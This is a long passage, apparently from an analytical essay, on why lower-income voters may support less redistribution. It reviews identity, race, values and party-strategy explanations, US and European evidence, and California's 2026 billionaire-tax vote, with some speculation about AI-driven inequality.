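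The result for redistribution is less secure than the one for immigration. Without the controls for local conditions, the fall in support is too small to distinguish from zero. The theory also predicts that richer people in damaged areas will want more redistribution, but their estimated support fell too, though by less. The survey did not record how people identified, and workers who blamed the government for letting their factories close might have lost faith in public spending without changing how they identified. The measure also combines questions about spending and taxation, so someone whose income had just fallen might have opposed a tax because she expected to pay it.

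Politicians' speeches changed as well. Between 2000 and 2015–16, members of Congress from districts more exposed to Chinese imports came to use fewer words about universal values, such as fairness, relative to words about loyalty and community. Only Republicans moved in this direction, and the harder-hit districts had not been moving that way before 2000. This fits a theory in which parties respond to voters, but it also makes the opinion data harder to interpret, because representatives may have persuaded voters in those districts to turn against redistribution.

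### Voting for a party because of its stand on race

A poor white voter in 1984 might have wanted higher taxes on the rich and still voted for Ronald Reagan because they agreed with him on race. Lee and Roemer (2006), in *Racism and redistribution in the United States*, tried to measure how much such votes reduced redistribution. They treated American elections from 1976 to 1992 as contests over two issues, the income tax and government policy on race.

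The median voter model doesn't work when elections are about two issues. Whatever policies one party offers, its opponent can usually find a combination that a majority prefers, so no pair of platforms is stable. Lee and Roemer avoided this problem by dividing each party into factions. Opportunists want only to win, while militants want the platform to match what the party's supporters want. A platform is stable if the party can't change it to please one faction more without displeasing the other.

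Voters in the model differ in their wages and racial views. Lee and Roemer measured racism by how much more warmly white respondents felt towards their own group than towards Black people, and by whether they thought the civil rights movement was pushing too fast. More racist voters care less about economic equality, which creates the anti-solidarity effect, and they dislike the Democrats' policies on race.

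Lee and Roemer then simulated two elections. In the first, government policy on race is fixed, so parties compete only on taxes and nobody can vote Republican because of race policy. The resulting rise in the tax rate measures the policy-bundle effect. In the second, parties again compete only on taxes, but every voter has the least racist views on the scale. The further rise in the tax rate measures the anti-solidarity effect.

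The results by period come from an earlier version of the paper, Lee and Roemer (2004). Lee, Roemer and van der Straeten (2005) did the same for Britain in *Racism, xenophobia, and redistribution*.

| Election period | Tax rate in the full model | Parties compete only on taxes | No racist views either | Policy-bundle share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1976–80 | 29.3% | 37.0% | 47.4% | 42% |
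| United States, 1980–84 | 34.6% | 40.1% | 45.7% | 49% |
| United States, 1984–88 | 31.1% | 36.6% | 47.0% | 35% |
| United States, 1988–92 | 28.7% | 32.4% | 42.7% | 27% |
| Britain, 1997 | 33% | 40% | 51% | 39% |

Racism thus lowered the American tax rate by 11 to 18 percentage points. Lee and Roemer describe the two effects as about equal, but in their detailed results the anti-solidarity effect is larger in every period. The policy-bundle effect mainly lowered the Republican tax rate, which in 1984–88 was 23.9% in the full model and 32.3% when parties competed only on taxes. The Democratic rate differed much less, at 37.1% and 38.6%.

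These figures depend on some strong assumptions. Nobody could observe the exact tax rate each party stood for, so Lee and Roemer gave the Democrats the rate from before Reagan's tax reforms and the Republicans the rate from after them. The split between the two effects is especially uncertain. A racist voter may choose the Republicans because of their race policy or because she does not want to help the poor. Her vote is the same either way, so Lee and Roemer had to assume a value for one of the model's parameters to separate the two effects. The model also gives the Democrats 56% of the vote in 1980–84, when they lost.

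The policy-bundle effect also depends on which combinations of policies the parties offer. Before the civil rights era, white southerners could vote for Democrats who supported both segregation and generous public spending, so racist voters did not have to give up redistribution. Lee and Roemer suspect that the effect was small or absent then. In their account, it grew when those politicians disappeared from the Democratic Party and no third party offered the same combination.

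Jean-Marie Le Pen's National Front came closer to that combination in France in 2002, strongly opposing immigration but taking a centrist position on the size of the public sector. Lee and colleagues estimated a policy-bundle effect close to zero in France, and also in Denmark in 2001, where a right-wing government had just won power largely because of immigration. They estimated that hostility to immigrants still reduced the public sector in both countries through the anti-solidarity effect, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation of voters' views about its proper size. Roemer and Van der Straeten (2004) had earlier estimated the reduction in Denmark at half a standard deviation, which suggests how much the results depend on the details of the model. In *Racism, Xenophobia, and Distribution*, their 2007 book on all four countries, Roemer, Lee and Van der Straeten estimated that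 both left and right would have proposed 10–20% more redistribution if no voter had held racist views.

### What the models predict if AI displaces workers

The models make different predictions about what happens when the gap between the rich and everyone else grows. Bonomi and colleagues expect a wider gap to intensify class conflict and lead voters to identify by class again. If AI doubled mean income in the numerical example above and the whole gain went to the upper class, immigration would have to matter several times as much as before to keep voters identifying by culture.

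Shayo's formula is less reassuring. A wider income gap lowers the status of the poor as a class, and an AI boom that makes the country richer than its rivals raises the status of the nation. Both changes push poor voters to identify with the nation and favor lower taxes. But the average citizen also becomes much richer than poor voters, which makes it harder for them to identify with the nation. The formula alone doesn't show which effect is stronger.

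The effect also depends on who loses work. Industrial robots and trade with China hurt workers who were less educated and more conservative, which widened the economic gap between conservatives and progressives. AI may hurt many educated workers, such as translators, who are more likely to be progressive. If it narrows that gap, Bonomi and colleagues' model implies that class identity becomes more likely where culture had been the deeper division. But Gennaioli and Tabellini's trade model includes an opposing effect. If progressives suffer most of the job losses, they may demand limits on AI that conservatives reject, which would make AI policy itself a cultural conflict. It is therefore doubtful that office workers would react to AI as workers reacted to the China shock.

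The policy-bundle effect is easier to predict. It should weaken if AI makes a low tax much more costly to the median voter, as in the first worked example. Lee and Roemer's model also implies that it would nearly vanish if a party combined strict immigration policy with a large tax on AI wealth. Such a party could win back voters who want both, although its supporters might insist on excluding immigrants from the benefits.

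## The case that these voters are not acting against their interests

The explanations above assume that many people with modest incomes vote for less redistribution than would suit them. Thomas Frank popularised this idea in *What's the Matter with Kansas?* (2004), which asked why working people in his home state had joined a Republican movement that favoured tax cuts and deregulation. He argued that conservatives had recruited them with populist appeals about abortion, guns and schools, while Democrats gave up economic populism to court affluent professionals. Sceptics reply that many of these voters were not poor, or were not giving up anything they wanted.

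### Who left the Democratic Party

The political scientist Larry Bartels checked Frank's account against half a century of data from the American National Election Studies. He first defined the working class as people in the bottom third of family incomes, below $35,000 in 2004, and found that white voters in this group had not become less Democratic. Frank (2020) recalls in *On the Uses of Expertise* that he objected to this definition because it includes pensioners and people just out of college but leaves out many union members with average pay, and that he proposed using education instead. Bartels (2006) therefore repeated the analysis for white voters without a college degree in *What's the Matter with What's the Matter with Kansas?*.

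The table gives his estimates of how the Democratic share of their presidential vote changed between 1952 and 2004, in percentage points.

| Family income | Whole country | South | Rest of the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | −14.6 | −31.6 | −10.4 |
| Middle third | −9.9 | −24.6 | −5.1 |
| Bottom third | +4.5 | −10.3 | +11.2 |
| All incomes | −5.9 | −19.7 | −1.0 |

Outside the South, the Democrats lost better-off voters and gained poorer ones. Over the whole period, white voters without degrees were more likely to be in the top third of incomes than in the bottom third. A high-earning builder without a degree who stops voting for higher taxes is doing what the median voter model predicts.

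In Bartels' figures, Democratic candidates had won only about 50% of the vote since 1976 among white voters without degrees in the bottom third of incomes. Economic self-interest alone does not explain this, because a purely selfish voter in that group would nearly always choose the party that redistributes more. The Democrats' collapse in the South also supports the argument about race, because it came after the national party backed civil rights in the 1960s and included the poorest white voters.

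Bartels also estimated how strongly opinions on each issue predicted votes from 1984 to 2004. Among white voters without degrees, views on government spending predicted votes more than twice as strongly as views on abortion did. Views on abortion predicted votes about twice as strongly among graduates as among non-graduates. In 2004, more non-graduates felt closer to the Republicans than to the Democrats on government jobs, by nine percentage points, while the Democrats led by the same margin on abortion.

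These results count against the idea that cultural issues drew economically left-wing voters to the right. But a voter's opinion about spending can differ from her material interest. A poor voter who thinks the Democrats spend too much is voting in line with her opinion when she votes Republican. She may hold that opinion because she dislikes the people she expects to receive the money, or because her party holds it.

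### What changed after 2004

Bartels' description of the trend soon became outdated. Frank cites a 2009 study by the sociologist David Brady and two colleagues, who defined class by occupation and found that white working-class men had moved sharply towards the Republicans since 1992, including outside the South. In 2016, Donald Trump won white voters without degrees by 39 points.

The pattern by income changed too. In 2000, Al Gore won voters earning less than $50,000 by one to 20 points, depending on the income bracket, according to American Experiment's *From country club to Sam's Club* (2025). In 2024, Kamala Harris lost voters earning less than $50,000 by two points and won those earning more than $100,000 by four. Prices rose by about 80% between the two elections, so voters below $50,000 were considerably poorer in 2024 than in 2000, which makes the Democrats' loss among them more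 striking.

The weight voters give to cultural issues may also have changed. In research by the political scientist William Marble, reported in City Journal, working-class voters came to emphasise culture, while white graduates moved left on economics, which brought their economic views into line with their cultural ones.

The Democrats won back both houses of Congress in November 2026 without closing the education gap. Hopkins (2026), in *Democrats Did Better With Non-College White Voters in 2026*, reports that they won 40% of white voters without degrees, up seven points from 2024, and 57% of white graduates, up five. Mesa (2026), in *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts*, compares polls of voters of all races and finds that the gap widened. The Republican lead among people without degrees shrank from 13 points to two, but the Democratic lead among graduates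 grew from 11 points to 28. The two polls used different methods, so it is unclear whether the gap grew or shrank slightly, but it remains large.

Kansas itself elected a Democratic senator for the first time since 1932. *Hamilton wins* (Hills, 2026) reports that he is a pastor, which may have reassured religious voters. Economic discontent probably helped too, since about two-thirds of voters nationally said that Trump's policies had made economic conditions worse. Such voters were reacting to their economic circumstances, but people can vote against a government after prices rise without wanting redistribution. The Democrats had not become widely liked either. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), they were not much more popular than the Republicans.

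*Oväntat jämnt i valet* (Proletären, 2026) reports that an exit poll from Sweden's September 2026 election suggested the anti-immigration Sweden Democrats had lost ground among workers, and seven points among first-time voters. The left-wing parties and their centrist ally led the early count by only about 20,000 votes. Gonzalez (2026), in *Sweden's center left looks set to win in tight election race*, still judged the far right to be strong. Workers' loyalty to such parties can weaken, but one exit poll does not show that they have returned to voting by income.

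### Values that count for more as income rises

The debate about Kansas concerns poor conservatives, yet rich liberals who vote for higher taxes on themselves also vote against their material self-interest. Enke, Polborn and Wu (2023), in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, argue that the second group does so more often. They assume that everyone has values, but that people can better afford to vote on them as they get richer. In their model, a voter's satisfaction with a government is

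(1 − w) × material benefit + w × fit with her values,

where the weight w rises with her absolute income. Her material benefit from a policy depends on her income relative to the average, as in the median voter model.

Suppose that a poor conservative would be one unit worse off materially under the Republicans than under the Democrats, but prefers Republican values by one unit. A rich liberal would be one unit better off materially under the Republicans, but prefers Democratic values by one unit. If material interests have a weight of 0.4 and values a weight of 0.6, the poor conservative prefers the Republicans overall by 0.2 units, and the rich liberal prefers the Democrats by the same amount.

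| Voter | Weight on values | Material gain from the Republicans | Fit with Republican values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor conservative | 0.4 | −1 | +1 | −0.2 |
| Rich liberal | 0.6 | +1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Poor conservative after all incomes rise in proportion | 0.6 | −1 | +1 | +0.2 |
| Rich liberal after all incomes rise in proportion | 0.8 | +1 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Poor conservative after only the rich gain | 0.4 | −2 | +1 | −0.8 |
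| Poor conservative who gains but falls further behind | 0.6 | −2 | +1 | −0.2 |

A poor conservative and a rich liberal both start out preferring the Democrats, but only the rich liberal does so against her material interest. If every income rises in the same proportion, the poor conservative moves to the Republicans without any identity switching, because her values now outweigh her material interest when she votes.

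The prediction for AI therefore depends on who gets the gains. Growth that everyone shares would make values matter more and could weaken support for redistribution among poor conservatives. If all the gains go to the rich, poor conservatives have more reason to vote for redistribution. In the last row, the voter grows richer but falls further behind the average, and the two effects cancel out.

The weights in the table are much further apart than those Enke and colleagues measured. They asked 1,198 Americans to divide 100 points among five economic and five social issues according to how much each would affect their vote. People earning less than $10,000 gave each social issue about 8.4 points, for a total of about 42. People earning at least $150,000 gave each about 1.1 points more (13%), for a total of about 47.5. If the same relationship held over time, doubling every income would move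 only about 1.4 of the 100 points from economic to social issues. An AI boom would have to raise incomes enormously for this effect alone to turn many voters away from economic issues.

Enke and colleagues found a larger difference in votes between rich liberals, who were in the top third of incomes and the most liberal third in moral views, and poor conservatives, who were in the bottom third of incomes and the most conservative third. The rich liberals were more than 20 percentage points more likely to vote Democratic than the poor conservatives were to vote Republican. But the groups were based only on income and moral views. The poor conservatives therefore include Black voters who may support the Democrats because of civil rights, so race could account for part of the difference.

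The result undermines the idea that only poor people vote against their material interests. Rich people who do so generally add to support for redistribution.

The model explains the recent history of poor conservatives less well. Enke and colleagues acknowledge that rich liberals became richer over time but poor conservatives mostly did not, so rising incomes cannot explain why poor conservatives moved to the Republicans. They suggest that the parties moved further apart on social issues, which would make values matter more to voters at any income.

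### Jobs and wages instead of transfers

A coal miner might prefer a policy that keeps her mine open to one that replaces her lost wages with a monthly cheque for the same amount. The median voter model cannot explain this preference, because voters in it care only about consumption and leisure. Kuziemko, Longuet-Marx and Naidu (2023), in *Compensate the Losers?*, suggest some reasons for it. She may value the respect that comes with earning a living, or features of the job such as independence or a short commute. She may also think the benefit system is inefficient or corrupt.

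Kuziemko and colleagues use "predistribution" to mean policies that change what people earn before taxes and benefits, such as job guarantees, minimum wages, stronger unions and limits on imports. In American surveys going back to the 1940s, each additional year of education is associated with 0.05 to 0.1 standard deviations less support for a government job guarantee, or 0.2 to 0.4 for a four-year degree. In surveys since the 1970s, each additional year is associated with about 0.04 standard deviations less support for the minimum wage.

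Less educated voters differ from graduates on economic policy mainly in wanting more action on jobs and pay. Education makes less difference to views on redistribution. Educated people are slightly more willing to tax the rich and slightly less keen on transfers to the poor.

Kuziemko and colleagues argue that the Democrats stopped meeting this demand. In years when a Democrat was Speaker, predistribution accounted for nearly 20% of votes in the House of Representatives before the 1970s, but only about 10% since. Unions' share of the money the party received from political action committees, which collect and donate campaign funds, fell from 90% in 1968 to 40% in 1980. The New Democrats, a faction sceptical of intervention in labour markets, gained influence.

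Less educated voters began to leave the Democratic Party at about the same time. In the 1940s, each additional year of education made a person three percentage points less likely to identify as a Democrat. The relationship began to change in about 1976 and reached zero in 2000. Each additional year now makes a person three points more likely to identify as a Democrat.

About half of this shift disappears when Kuziemko and colleagues control for which party people expect to keep the country prosperous. That does not prove that economic policy caused half of it, because someone who left the Democrats over abortion might then think less of their economic record. The question about prosperity is also not specifically about jobs or wages.

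The success of the New Democrats is better evidence. They were more socially conservative than other Democrats, yet educated voters, who tend to be socially liberal, were especially likely to support them, both in polls about hypothetical presidential contests and in the House elections of the 1980s. If social issues had been decisive, educated voters should have preferred the other Democrats. But most of Kuziemko and colleagues' analysis ends in 2015, so it explains the early decades of the realignment better than the Trump years.

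Kuziemko and colleagues also point out that centre-left parties across Western democracies have replaced blue-collar voters with educated ones since the 1970s. A change in American campaign finance can hardly explain the shift in other countries, though parties there may have moved away from predistribution for other reasons.

Bartels' data suggest that a return to older economic policies might not win these voters back. He scored opinions in 2004 from 0, for leaving people to get ahead on their own, to 1, for a government guarantee of a job and a good standard of living. White voters without degrees averaged 0.39, and they placed the Republicans at 0.32 and the Democrats at 0.63. So they could want a job guarantee more than graduates did and still think the Democrats went too far.

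A worker who rejects a universal dividend from AI wealth may likewise want a job, whatever she thinks of immigrants. Polls that compare a job guarantee with a basic income are useful for this reason. Her preference could cost her money, though, because a minimum wage does nothing for someone no employer wants to hire. If AI eventually performs every essential task, most income will go to the owners of capital, and policies that raise wages will affect only a small share of income. The government could still create jobs, but it would have to tax capital to pay for them.

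### Interests wider than income

If material self-interest strongly shaped opinions, researchers could predict people's views on a policy from what they stand to gain or lose. For decades, most political scientists thought such predictions were poor. In a summary of their work for ProSocial World, Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban quote a 2008 book, *The American Voter Revisited*, which reported a consensus that "self-interest is not a major determinant of issue attitudes or voting choices".

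The main exception is when people have a clear stake in a policy. Dennis Chong, Jack Citrin and Patricia Conley argued in 2001 that these people follow their interests, while people without a clear stake are more open to arguments about the good of society (summarised in Wikisum's *Chong, Citrin, and Conley*).

In the first worked example, a low tax cost the median voter far more once AI had doubled mean income. If Chong and colleagues are right, this larger stake makes her opinion more likely to follow her interest, provided she can see what she would receive. A regular payment into her bank account would make the stake clearer than a promise of better public services.

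Weeden and Kurzban reject the old consensus but do not claim that self-interest explains everything. In their book *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind*, they count other things besides income as interests. For example, a woman who might need an abortion has a personal stake in whether it is legal, and a member of a minority has a stake in laws against discrimination. In *Self-Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes* (2017), they also note that researchers in the 1950s had found self-interest important in views on social welfare.

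Part of the dispute is over whether to control for ideology when measuring the effect of self-interest. Suppose that poor people are 20 points more likely than rich people to support a benefit, but only five points more likely when researchers compare people with the same ideology. If being poor made people left-wing, the true effect of income is 20 points, and controlling for ideology hides most of it. If they learned their ideology from their parents, the 20-point figure exaggerates the effect of self-interest. The economist Bryan Caplan takes the second view. In *Rejoinder to Weeden*, he says he would change his mind if controls such as ideology shrank the measured effects of self-interest by less than 25% and had only small effects themselves. This test would be unfair to Weeden and Kurzban if ideology is partly a product of self-interest.

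Caplan's other objection is harder to answer. In *Conspiracy Theory*, he imagines someone who volunteers at a soup kitchen every week and gets one free lunch at McDonald's each year. The lunch is far too small a benefit to explain the volunteering. Similarly, if a rich woman votes for a party that supports abortion rights and would raise her taxes, researchers need to estimate what each policy is worth to her before they call her vote selfish. Without such estimates, they can find an interest behind almost any vote, and no evidence could count against the theory.

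### Telling a value from a manipulated belief

Suppose that AI has doubled mean income, and the voter who earns 45,000 knows that a 10% tax would leave her 16,500 a year worse off than under the rate that suits her best. She supports the 10% tax anyway because she thinks that higher taxes are wrong. She has not made a mistake, but her household still loses the money, and other households on similar incomes lose the same amount even if they do not share her values. The sceptics can therefore argue that she is rational without showing that the country redistributes as much as its poorer voters need.

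Her case is different if she opposes the higher tax because a campaign has convinced her that she would lose from it. Researchers could ask what she expects to pay and receive, then give her the correct figures. If she changes her mind, she opposed the tax because of a false belief. If she believes the new figures and still opposes the tax, her opposition is more likely to come from a value she holds.

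They could also vary the amount at stake. Someone who understands the cost of acting on a value should be less willing to do so as the cost rises, as the Jerusalem students were when helping their own faculty became more expensive. A voter who wrongly thinks she would lose from the tax will not respond to the true cost until somebody tells her what it is.

A third approach is to change who gives the advice. *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) reports an experiment in which people were less persuaded by an economic recommendation if its source also took a moral position they rejected. The moral message alone did not appear to change their economic views, and the effect was absent when the moral and economic statements came from different sources. If a voter accepts a tax when a neutral expert recommends it but rejects it when a supporter of abortion rights does, her objection is probably not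 based on her values about tax. She may still be reasonable, since people who share her morals may be more likely to share her interests.

None of these tests can show where a value came from. A party can teach people over many years that the poor deserve little help, and someone who has absorbed that lesson will keep her view even when she knows what it costs her. People may also reject a correction because it comes from the other side, which makes a false belief persist like a value. Researchers who correct a voter's figures therefore need to ask whether she believed the correction, as well as whether she changed her mind about the tax.

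## The case that money, parties and tax design are the main obstacle

Gallup has asked Americans since 1992 whether high earners pay their fair share of tax, and a majority has regularly said they pay too little. Congress has cut taxes on high earners several times since, including in 2001, 2003 and 2017. One explanation is that voters would choose more redistribution if asked directly, but seldom get the chance. Wealthy people organise against it, parties tie it to other issues, and opponents find a way to make voters fear any particular tax. On this view, group identity matters mainly because the people who would have to pay can use it to resist redistribution.

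### Parties with an unpopular programme

A party that serves rich people needs votes from people who are not rich. The political scientist Daniel Ziblatt, who studied how European conservatives coped with the spread of voting rights, called this the conservative dilemma. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson applied the idea to the United States in *Let Them Eat Tweets* (2020). Such a party can accept some redistribution, or it can compete on religion, nationality or race. As incomes grow more unequal, accepting redistribution costs its rich supporters more, so Hacker and Pierson expect the party to rely more on appeals to identity.

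Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argue that Republican leaders have for decades used appeals to group identity to win votes for policies that favour the rich, a strategy they call plutocratic populism. Allied organisations, including Christian conservative groups, the National Rifle Association and right-wing media, did much of the persuading. In 2016 Donald Trump campaigned on immigration and promised to protect Social Security and Medicare. In 2017 Republicans in Congress tried to repeal Barack Obama's health insurance law and then passed a large tax cut. Only 29% of Americans approved of the tax bill in a Gallup poll that December, and the Tax Policy Center estimated that the top 1% would get about a fifth of the benefit in 2018. A party that campaigned only on taxes would have struggled to win with that programme.

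Hacker and Pierson think politicians have much more freedom to stir up cultural conflict than Gennaioli and Tabellini's model allows, which would make the policy-bundle effect partly deliberate. Margit Tavits and Joshua Potter's *The Effect of Inequality and Social Identity on Party Strategies* (2015) offers some support for this. Across several dozen countries, right-wing parties emphasized values more when inequality was higher, but mainly where existing social divisions gave them an audience. This suggests that parties can exploit existing divisions more easily than they can create new ones.

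Rich donors do not control which appeals succeed. In the 2016 Republican primaries, a group supporting Jeb Bush raised more than $100 million, but voters chose Trump, who promised tariffs that many business leaders opposed. This partly fits Hacker and Pierson's account, in which party leaders handed persuasion to outside groups and then could not restrain them. Still, the result means that some of the demand for Trump's message came from voters.

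### Whose opinions become law

Martin Gilens, who wrote *Why Americans Hate Welfare*, later studied the influence of the rich with Benjamin Page in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people supported a specific policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th income percentiles. They also recorded which major interest groups took a side and whether the government made the change within four years.

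Gilens and Page found that average citizens' opinions predicted US policy when considered alone. When they added affluent citizens and interest groups to the same calculation, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the one for affluent citizens fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. Policy changes that four in five affluent people supported were adopted about 45% of the time, compared with about 18% for changes that only one in five supported. If average citizens really have almost no influence, their feelings about immigrants can't be the main reason the United States redistributes so little.

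The main reply is that affluent and middle-income people usually want the same thing. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalyzed the same data and found majorities of both groups on the same side in 1,594 of the 1,779 cases. In the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) also showed with simulated data that Gilens and Page's method tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens, because it has to separate two very similar sets of opinions.

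Counting majorities also has a weakness, because it treats a 51 to 49 split the same as an 80 to 20 split. In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens looked only at proposals on which the groups' support differed by at least ten points, and found that policy followed the affluent and hardly responded to the middle. So the affluent probably have more influence, but the near-zero estimate of everyone else's influence is much less well supported than its fame suggests.

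"Affluent" in Gilens's data also means an income at the 90th percentile, about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Many dentists earn that much, so the data show little about billionaires. Gilens found that affluent people were more conservative than others on economics and more liberal on moral questions. If affluent people had less influence, the United States would probably have a higher minimum wage and more progressive taxes, but also more conservative laws on issues like abortion.

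### Votes on one policy at a time

In a referendum, a voter can support a higher minimum wage without also supporting the Democrats' position on immigration. Several Republican states have held referendums on such policies, including some on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The Affordable Care Act offered states federal money to extend Medicaid to more adults, but many Republican legislatures refused.

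The table compares support for each measure with the Republican vote for president, governor or senator on the same ballot.

| State and year | Measure | Voted for the measure | Voted Republican | Smallest possible share who did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2018 | Medicaid expansion | 61% | 60% | about 20% |
| Nebraska, 2018 | Medicaid expansion | 54% | 59% | about 13% |
| Utah, 2018 | Medicaid expansion | 53% | 63% | about 16% |
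| South Dakota, 2022 | Medicaid expansion | 56% | 62% | about 18% |
| Arkansas, 2018 | Minimum wage of $11 | 68% | 65% | about 33% |
| Florida, 2020 | Minimum wage of $15 | 61% | 51% | about 12% |
| Missouri, 2024 | Minimum wage of $15 and paid sick leave | 58% | 58% | about 16% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. In Florida, 61% voted for the higher wage and 51% for Trump, which adds up to 112%, so at least 12% of voters chose both if everyone voted in both contests. The true overlap was almost certainly larger. Missouri and Oklahoma also approved Medicaid expansion in the summer of 2020, with 53% and just over 50% of the vote.

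Legislators then resisted some of these results. Utah legislators replaced the voters' measure with a smaller one. Missouri legislators refused to fund Medicaid expansion until the state's highest court ruled against them, and in 2025 they repealed the paid sick leave that voters had approved the year before. These cases fit the argument that policy can lag behind what voters want.

Votes on Medicaid expansion and the minimum wage are weaker evidence about redistribution through taxes. The federal government pays 90% of the cost of Medicaid expansion, so a state's voters were mostly spending money raised in other states. Employers and customers bear most of the cost of a minimum wage. Support also has limits. In 2024 Californians narrowly rejected an $18 minimum wage, although their state is far more Democratic than Arkansas.

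The anti-solidarity effect may be strongest in states that never held a vote on Medicaid expansion. By 2025 ten states had not expanded the programme. Most were in the South, and few let citizens put a law on the ballot. *The Racial Divide in State Medicaid Expansions* (Colleen Grogan and Sunggeun Park, 2017) found that states with larger Black populations were less likely to expand Medicaid, and that states' decisions followed white opinion more closely than Black opinion. The results from Idaho and Utah therefore can't show how Alabama would vote.

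### California's tax on billionaires

On 3 November 2026, Californians voted on a tax that would have fallen only on billionaires. The vote is one of the closest tests so far of whether voters will tax AI wealth, because many of the state's billionaires made their money as executives or investors in technology companies. Two other measures on the ballot make the result easier to interpret.

| | Proposition 40 | Proposition 42 | Proposition 3 |
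|---|---|---|---|
| What it would do | Tax billionaires once, at 5% of their net worth | Ban new state taxes on financial assets and other personal property, and most retroactive taxes | Make permanent the higher tax rates on incomes above about $371,000 for a single person |
| Where the money would go | 90% to health care, the rest to education, food assistance and administration | Raises no money | 89% to schools, 11% to community colleges |
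| Official estimate | Tens of billions of dollars in total | Future tax revenue may be lower | $5–15 billion a year |
| Votes in favour | 47.1% | 51.7% | Nearly 59% |
| Result | Rejected | Passed | Passed |

The terms come from the California Secretary of State's official voter guide (*Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes* and *Provides Permanent Funding for Schools and Health Care*). Proposition 40 applied to anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026, so that people could not escape it by moving after the campaign began. It generally excluded real estate, pensions and retirement accounts. The rates in Proposition 3 date from 2012 and would otherwise have expired in 2031.

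Proposition 40 lost by 52.8% to 47.2% in the Associated Press count of 9 November (Hwang, 2026, *It's official*). The state's own count that day had 5,789,026 votes against and 5,159,356 in favour (Newsweek, 2026, *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide*). By 20 November the share against was 52% (ABC News, 2026, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*). The table's figure for Proposition 42 is also from 9 November. Its figure for Proposition 3 is from the morning after the election (Echelman, 2026, *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions*). All of these counts preceded certification.

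### How support fell short

Early support for California's proposed billionaire tax was broad but not overwhelming. Fox Business' *Majority of California voters back billionaire wealth tax* reported a survey in which 60% of likely voters favoured the tax, although 52% expected it to drive businesses away, so at least 12% favoured it despite expecting that effect. A January poll paid for by wealthy opponents put support at 48% (Graham, 2026, *Poll Funded by Opponents of California’s Wealth Tax*). In March, about half of voters were in favour and 23% were unsure (Madden, 2026, *Proposed California billionaire tax shows early support in new poll*).

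In October, a Berkeley poll of registered voters found 45% in favour, 43% against and 12% undecided. If decided voters did not change their minds, the undecided must have voted about five to one against the tax. People who are unsure about a ballot measure often vote no because they know what they have now, so the late drop in support does not show how many votes the opposition's advertising changed.

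There was a lot of advertising. Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters, according to Hwang. That is about $65 for each vote against the tax. Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave more than $100 million to the main opposition committee.

The tax's sponsors expected it to cost the billionaires $100 billion. At that price, spending $378 million to defeat it made financial sense even if the money raised the chance of defeat by only 0.4 percentage points. Divided among some 39 million Californians, $100 billion comes to about $2,600 each, mostly in health care that they might never notice. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a great deal at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. AI could increase the small group's advantage if it creates larger fortunes for fewer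 people.

Supporters also faced opposition from much of their own political establishment. The Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, opposed the tax and endorsed Proposition 42. Allies such as the California Teachers Association also opposed the tax, though they supported Proposition 3. The sponsor, a health workers' union, had offered in June to cut the rate to 2%, but negotiations with Newsom's office failed. Hacker and Pierson's argument concerns a right-wing party that uses identity to protect the rich, whereas in California leading Democrats opposed a tax on the rich by citing the state budget.

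### Whether the tax would have paid for itself

Both sides told ordinary voters that their side's win would benefit them financially. In the voter guide, supporters said the tax would raise about $100 billion to replace federal health funding that Trump had cut. Opponents said it would cost the state $25 billion, because billionaires who left would stop paying income tax. A cleaner who believed the opponents was protecting her economic self-interest when she voted no.

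Economists disagreed just as widely. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford, estimated that the tax would raise about $30 billion but leave the state $38.9 billion worse off overall, according to Newsweek. A paper co-written by one of the measure's drafters estimated revenue of about $100 billion, and found that the billionaires pay only about $3.2 billion a year in state income tax. The Hoover figures imply about $69 billion in lost income tax, which is more than 21 years of the billionaires' payments at that rate. The two papers must therefore disagree about how much tax the billionaires would have paid in future, as well as how many would leave.

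A simple calculation shows why the answer is so sensitive. Suppose the tax raises R once and causes a permanent loss of L a year. With a discount rate of 3%, meaning that a dollar next year is worth about 97 cents now, the net gain is

R − L/0.03.

| Income tax lost each year | Net gain if the tax raises $30 billion | Net gain if it raises $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $13 billion | $83 billion |
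| $1 billion | −$3 billion | $67 billion |
| $3.2 billion (every billionaire leaves for good) | −$77 billion | −$7 billion |

The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst expected tens of billions in revenue and an annual loss of less than $1 billion. The state would probably have come out ahead on those figures, though not by $100 billion. The calculation leaves out growth in billionaires' incomes, which would increase the loss, and any damage to the wider economy.

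Capital flight was a real risk, as Brin and his co-founder Larry Page began moving away before the residency deadline. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, agreed to stay for eight years in return for shares he could sell to pay the tax. A one-time tax on existing residents is harder to avoid than an annual one, but only if they do not expect it.

### Distrust of the state, and the missing out-group

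In the California Secretary of State's voter guide, opponents devoted much of their argument to what politicians might do with the tax. They warned that the legislature could extend it to other people's savings, home equity and retirement funds without another vote. They also said state spending had risen by 79% since 2019 without better results on crime, housing or homelessness. Supporters replied that the tax could only ever apply to billionaires.

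Proposition 42 was a separate measure built on the fear about savings. In the California Secretary of State's guide, its supporters urge voters to protect their pensions and savings, which they note about 80% of Californians have, and don't mention billionaires. Shana Kushner Gadarian, a political psychologist, told ABC News that she guessed opponents wanted "to be for something rather than against something". Some voters may not have realised that they were also protecting Brin's shares. But 47.1% voted for the billionaire tax and 48.3% against the ban, so the totals are also consistent with most voters having understood that the two measures conflicted.

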